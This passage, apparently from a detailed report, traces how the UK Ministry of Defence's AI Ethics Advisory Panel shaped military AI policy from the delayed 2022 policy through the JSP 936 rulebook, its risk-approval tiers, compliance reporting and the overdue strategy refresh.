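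The MOD did not publish the policy in October as planned. On 1 November, a peer complained in the House of Lords that NATO had published its own AI strategy on 22 October, with principles such as lawfulness and accountability, while Britain had yet to publish one. The minister replied that officials had promised her the strategy for the autumn, and she had pointed out to them that autumn "had pretty well come and gone". She now expected it "in early course", according to the record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), and gave no reason for the delay. The MOD published both documents the following June, about eight months after the date it had given the panel for the policy. The panel did not meet in that time, so members could have commented only informally on any changes officials made to the text.

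### Members' reactions to the launch

Moyes (2022) published the first public reaction from a panel member, a critical response titled *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, on launch day for the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign. He welcomed the MOD's acceptance that ethics as well as law should decide which weapons were unacceptable. But he objected that the MOD had held no public consultation, and that its test for weapons that select and attack targets, "context-appropriate human involvement", "could mean almost anything".

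Moyes objected that the MOD did not require people to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates or over what area, or to understand its "target profile", the pattern of signals that makes it fire. He also objected that the MOD did not say whether a machine could select and fire on human beings. Officials had anticipated part of this problem in March 2021, when the DAU asked the panel whether language about "context-specific levels" of control would dilute the accountability principle.

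The minister had already used the phrase in the Lords the previous November, and in January 2022 campaigners wrote to the government that it marked a retreat. In the letter, published by UNA-UK (2022), the United Nations Association's British arm, they contrasted it with the earlier promise that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The MOD repeated that promise in the June policy, which answers part of the complaint. The old position was also weaker than it sounded because, as Moyes noted, the MOD had defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level command intent", which few if any real weapons could do. The new test applies to weapons that engineers can build now, but it is much vaguer.

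The MOD's second ethical principle refers to human "control", but its test for weapons requires only "involvement". Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who gave evidence to the Lords alongside Taddeo, objected to this and wanted "meaningful human control" instead.

The panel's reaction was milder when it met on 5 July 2022. Members described the new phrase as a "subtle change of focus", according to the Ministry of Defence's record. They saw "bounded autonomy", which presumably means letting a system act on its own only within set limits, as an important way to manage systems that adapt. One unnamed member thought Britain's position on autonomous weapons was cautious and therefore not world-leading. Moyes argued that clear norms would give industry more certainty and that Britain could gain geopolitically by leading on them.

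Defence suppliers had received the launch well, but few people outside defence circles knew about it. Members' other comments were mostly about next steps, including how to put the principles into practice and manage differences with allies. Whetham made a similar point a month later in King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calling the principles "a good foundation" with much work still to do. That work included the test for weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a September 2022 written answer in which Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, said officials were exploring how to deliver the policy, including "further elaboration" of context-appropriate human involvement.

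## The panel's part in putting the principles into practice

In June 2022 the MOD had five principles but no agreed way for project teams to apply them. The MOD took almost two years to write binding rules, and the panel discussed the work at every meeting in that time.

### From checklists to case studies

Members made several proposals in July 2022, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022). Peter Lee suggested legal and ethical checklists for practitioners. Colosimo proposed a "heatmap of compliance", a grid plotting the stages of a system's life against the strands of work behind a military capability, such as training, equipment and logistics. Taddeo warned against being too prescriptive and preferred a method with guidance on trade-offs. Members also saw a need for a compendium of past successes and failures, and for guidance on red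 lines.

They differed mainly over how much to leave to a team's judgement. A checklist is easy to audit, but a team can complete one without thinking. Taddeo's approach suits principles that can conflict, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a team has complied. Officials did not choose between these ideas at the meeting, and the DAU agreed to bring a paper on its plans to the next one.

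At that meeting, in April 2023, Chris Moore-Bick presented a draft whose title the MOD has redacted. He called it an "idealised end state" and asked for comments, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023). The MOD used almost the same phrase, "ideal end state", in the cover note to its eventual rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In January 2024 officials told the panel that they had been developing the rulebook "over the last year". The April draft was therefore probably an early version of the rulebook, or a paper that fed into it, and members did get to comment.

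The redactions hide most of what they said. In the readable parts, Jaya-Ratnam pointed out that people could use a system unethically even if it met every safety requirement. Moyes saw no clear direction yet and thought concrete case studies would help. Drone Wars UK later quoted his remark about direction when it complained that the ethical framework was still a draft.

In September 2023, the panel heard about three AI project teams. The CDEI and the DAU had held workshops with them to find out how they were applying the principles. One team worked on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and another on command and control. The third was exploring whether AI could predict the redeployment of service personnel. All three said they wanted to help people make better decisions, not to replace them.

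The CDEI found that the teams took ethical risks very seriously. Existing MOD processes covered some of the principles well, but others needed specific attention. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023) does not identify which. Three teams are a small sample, and the findings seem to rest largely on the teams' own accounts. The CDEI recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics during development. It also suggested common tools, such as an assurance framework and "model cards" that document a model's properties, and advice on building the principles into relationships with suppliers.

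Panel members broadly supported this approach. They thought workshops could guard against "ethics washing" better than checklists alone. They advised the MOD to keep managing risks when a project changed hands, to extend ethical assurance into industry, and to track recurring problems across projects. They also warned that teams might need help weighing the principles against each other and against military necessity.

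Officials adopted case studies and credited the panel. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024), Lincoln said in January 2024 that the MOD was continuing to work with project teams "as recommended by the panel" and was building a collection of cases. At that meeting, Lee presented a case from his own work, ATRACT, a three-year university project to develop drones that help frontline medics assess casualties in the first ten minutes after injury. His team completes an ethics checklist at regular intervals, much as he had proposed in 2022. Members discussed how to stop medics from trusting the machine too readily, and the DAU agreed to record the lessons.

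### The rulebook

JSP 936 is a Joint Service Publication, a type of document that sets rules for the whole of Defence. The MOD had issued it internally by May 2024 and published Part 1, the binding directive, that November. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), officials told the panel in May that they wanted advice on applying JSP 936, not feedback on its text. The January minutes record no comments on the text either. Members may have commented by email, but they do not seem to have debated the final wording at a meeting.

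The rules cover AI in weapons, surveillance, planning and personnel software. They exclude search engines, predictive text and common office tools where the resulting material carries little risk. "Must" marks a compulsory step, and "should" marks good practice. Among other things, a project team must:

1. identify the senior officer responsible for AI ethics in its organisation, and take legal advice
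2. assess ethical risks at the outset, and again after any material change
3. identify everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group
4. set out how humans are involved in each agreed use, and who is accountable
5. define the conditions in which the system will operate, put limits on its behaviour, and test it within and beyond those conditions
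6. monitor the system in use, and halt it safely if the ethical risks become unacceptable

The fifth step partly addresses Moyes's objection that the 2022 policy set no limits on where or for how long an autonomous weapon could operate. Teams now have to "constrain or bound" a system's behaviour, and the MOD lists limits on area, time and function as options. But teams can choose which of these to use, so an autonomous weapon need not have a time limit.

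The MOD also grounds its policy in "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners had wanted in 2022. It still expects teams to achieve that control through "context-appropriate human involvement". In January 2024, panel members had said this needed further work for systems with different degrees of autonomy.

Officials did not follow the panel's suggestion on red lines. The Ministry of Defence refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically but thinks this unlikely. The rulebook is closer to Taddeo's advice, since teams are expected to balance the principles differently in each case, but it does not include Colosimo's heatmap.

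### Who approves a project

Each use of AI gets a rating based on how likely the ethical risks are and how much harm they could do. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A Defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

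Teams rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This gives them a reason to build good safeguards, but a team can avoid senior scrutiny by overrating its safeguards. Weapons and "novel and contentious" uses get special attention, and teams must refer them to the DAU if the risk warrants top-level ownership. The written rules give the panel no part in approving projects.

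In each organisation, a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) is accountable for the system of checks. RAISOs must make sure that every AI project in their area has appropriate ethical assurance, that someone manages the risks when a team trades ethics against military effectiveness, and that accountability continues after a handover. The last duty matches the panel's advice of September 2023, although the panel was probably not its only source. RAISOs do not test or certify systems themselves. Each organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

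By September 2024 the MOD had appointed 18 RAISOs, one for each Defence organisation. Officials told the panel that they were "all in the foothills of this journey together". The MOD also recommends but does not require that large or ethically risky projects have an ethics manager and an independent way of assuring ethics. The independent assurance comes close to the board that the panel discussed in October 2021.

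### The risk assessment, and an imagined project

Dstl designed a toolkit for the ethical risk assessment and presented it to the panel in September 2024. In the first stage, a team does a quick triage of benefits, risks and possible safeguards, using a five-question template, a sheet of questions on each principle and a library of earlier uses. If the risk is medium or higher, the team moves to a second stage and consults specialists and the people affected. High and very high risks need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team records everything in a log.

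Suppose an Army team wants software to recommend routes for supply convoys. The team looks for similar projects in the library and answers the five questions in *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card for developers.

The questions are what the team wants to achieve, why it needs AI, who the system might affect, where the team will use it and how it might fail. The team answers that it wants faster planning, because planners cannot read all the incoming data in time. The software could affect drivers, planners and civilians on the roads, and the team will use it only in one mapped region. The software could rely on an old map and send a convoy over a damaged bridge, or a tired planner could approve a bad route without checking it.

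The team rates the risk as medium and moves to the second stage. It consults drivers, lawyers and data specialists, then adds two safeguards. The screen now shows the age of the map data, and a planner has to confirm each route. The project's senior owner must tell the Army's RAISO about it. "Medium" in the toolkit presumably corresponds to "moderate" in the rulebook, so the Army can approve the project itself or delegate the decision further down.

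Before using the software, the team tests it on separate data, including conditions outside the mapped region, and compares its routes with those of human planners. The team labels each route as AI-generated and monitors the results. If the Army later wants the software to dispatch vehicles without a planner, the team must reassess the risks. The project falls within the scope of the Army's annual statement, but the panel would see it only if officials chose it as a case study.

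The example also shows a weakness in rating residual risk. The rating depends on planners actually checking the routes, but people under pressure often accept what a machine recommends.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes, panel members asked who would keep the toolkit's log up to date and where teams would find the necessary expertise. They also suggested giving users a way to provide feedback and reducing the number of options at the second stage. Dstl was still refining the toolkit for Part 2 of the rulebook, which contains guidance, but the minutes do not record which suggestions it accepted.

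### Buying in a hurry

In May 2024 officials asked the panel how the rules should work for urgent capability requirements, the fast-track purchases that the MOD makes for operations. They expected these purchases to include AI soon, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and wanted to balance "tempo and rigour".

Members thought Britain needed agile procurement but questioned whether the MOD should give up robustness and reliability for speed. They also stressed that some legal requirements could not change. One suggestion was that if a rushed timetable cut testing time and so made a system's behaviour harder to predict, the MOD might compensate by making the system easier to explain.

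That would be hard to do with many modern systems, so the MOD relies on testing instead in JSP 936. A rushed purchase would therefore cut back on testing, the safeguard the rulebook depends on most. Simpler systems might avoid this problem, but they might not meet the urgent need.

The minutes record no decision. The later training card tells developers that urgent projects may need an amended approach to handling and owning risk. It also says that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage", and advises developers to reuse earlier work from the library.

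### Training cards and AI agents

The card is part of the training tool that Whetham's team built for Dstl. The team adapted an earlier set of military ethics playing cards, which it had translated into 12 languages. The new cards give developers questions to discuss and case studies. In September 2024 panel members advised the team to present the cards as a help to developers, and agreed that nobody should treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Whetham showed the panel a nearly finished version in February 2025.

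The published tool carries a disclaimer that it does not replace a risk assessment. The disclaimer matters because the tool's card on risk lists four ratings but leaves out the rulebook's "severe" rating, so a developer who relied on it would not learn that severe risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary.

Most of the February 2025 meeting was about AI agents, systems that pursue goals and take actions instead of only answering questions. Colosimo warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk. He described ways to contain it, such as independent safeguards, checks while the system runs and formal limits set by the operator. He said engineers could adapt existing techniques to police swarms of physical machines, but that this might be harder in cyberspace.

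Members noted that each new agent adds points of failure, and that people are usually poor at describing what they want. They thought existing benchmarks were not yet good enough and called for Defence-specific tests of humans and machines working together. They also wanted training to enable people to disagree with an agent. Lincoln had asked whether and when AI policy needed new permissions for agents, but the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes record no answer. Members were still asking for more attention to agents in December 2025.

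### The Defence AI Centre

The DAIC manages JSP 936 jointly with the DAU and coordinates training for the roles that the rulebook creates. It also develops central assurance guidance, which some organisations adapt to their own work. In February 2024 it published a *Defence AI Playbook* describing possible uses of AI. It has run events for small companies, and in 2023 it invited panel members to a hackathon on large language models. Panel members said in September 2024 that the centre's senior staff would have to be involved for operational teams to adopt the risk toolkit.

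The centre's influence is limited, however. The House of Commons Defence Committee examined it in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The centre's head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, and industry witnesses were unsure where it was based or whether it had premises at all. The committee recommended giving the centre its own building and making the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, responsible for driving the adoption of AI.

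The MOD has since reorganised under a programme called Defence Reform. In October 2025 it still described the DAIC as a central body that supports the RAISOs, but the DAIC's place in the new structure is unclear.

### Evidence of compliance

The MOD's October 2025 report on the RAISOs' first assurance statements describes responsible AI in Defence as being at a "formative stage". It lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, one fewer than the year before, without explaining the drop. Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, so up to eight had not. Some of these may have had little need for it, since a minority reported that they were not yet using AI.

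In every statement, the most significant challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. This suggests the panel was right to ask where teams would find expertise for their risk assessments. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped in addition to doing their main jobs. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, because suppliers varied in what they could deliver.

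The Ministry of Defence (MOD) concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Readers cannot check this, because the report does not give the number of AI systems in use, risk assessments completed, or projects referred upwards or stopped. The report also urges the MOD to act on "the report's recommendations" without listing any.

In February 2025 the DAU planned to present an analysis of the statements at the panel's next meeting. By the time the panel met in December, the MOD had published its report, and the minutes do not record any discussion of it.

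The MOD's central records also appear to have gaps. A freedom of information request showed that the MOD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). JSP 936 requires staff to label products made with AI, but exempts low-risk work with office tools. The lack of central tracking may therefore comply with the rules, but it leaves the MOD unable to tell how widely staff use AI in making policy.

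### The overdue refresh

The Defence Committee left the ethics of military AI to the earlier Lords inquiry and concentrated on delivery. It thought the 2022 strategy had the right ambitions but lacked clear action plans and measures of progress. Two and a half years after the strategy's launch, only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The MOD had an implementation plan but had not published it, and had missed its target of providing cloud computing for secret material by the end of 2022.

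The Defence Committee also found parts of the strategy out of date, since armed forces were already using some capabilities that the strategy described as future ones. One witness, the retired Air Marshal Edward Stringer, doubted that updating it would help, because the technology would always change faster than the document. The committee asked the MOD to say whether the new government was still committed to the strategy, and to keep adapting it.

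The refresh was due around June 2024, but in December 2025 Moore-Bick was still presenting "emerging thinking" on it. He suggested resilience and clearer governance as possible subjects and asked the panel to suggest others.

Members wanted the new document to cover AI agents, cyber security and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They asked for clear definitions to stop suppliers passing off ordinary software as AI, and for case studies showing who makes decisions besides the RAISOs. They also advised the MOD to discuss the ethical risks of not using AI, and thought it could be more ambitious in shaping norms on weapons and international law.

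The panel's most detailed advice was about human judgement. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the meeting that software which supports targeting decisions causes harm only if a person believes a false output and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge the software. Members also warned that software used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, and that human oversight could gradually become secondary to the technology's requirements. The ministry's minutes record a suggestion that future doctrine might track how different AI systems had contributed to many smaller actions, and how people had checked them.

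It is unclear whether the MOD has finished the refresh. Pressure for clearer rules grew in October 2026, when Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". Later that month, Overton (2026) criticised secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards in *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026 because the MOD had promised to revisit it at least every two years.
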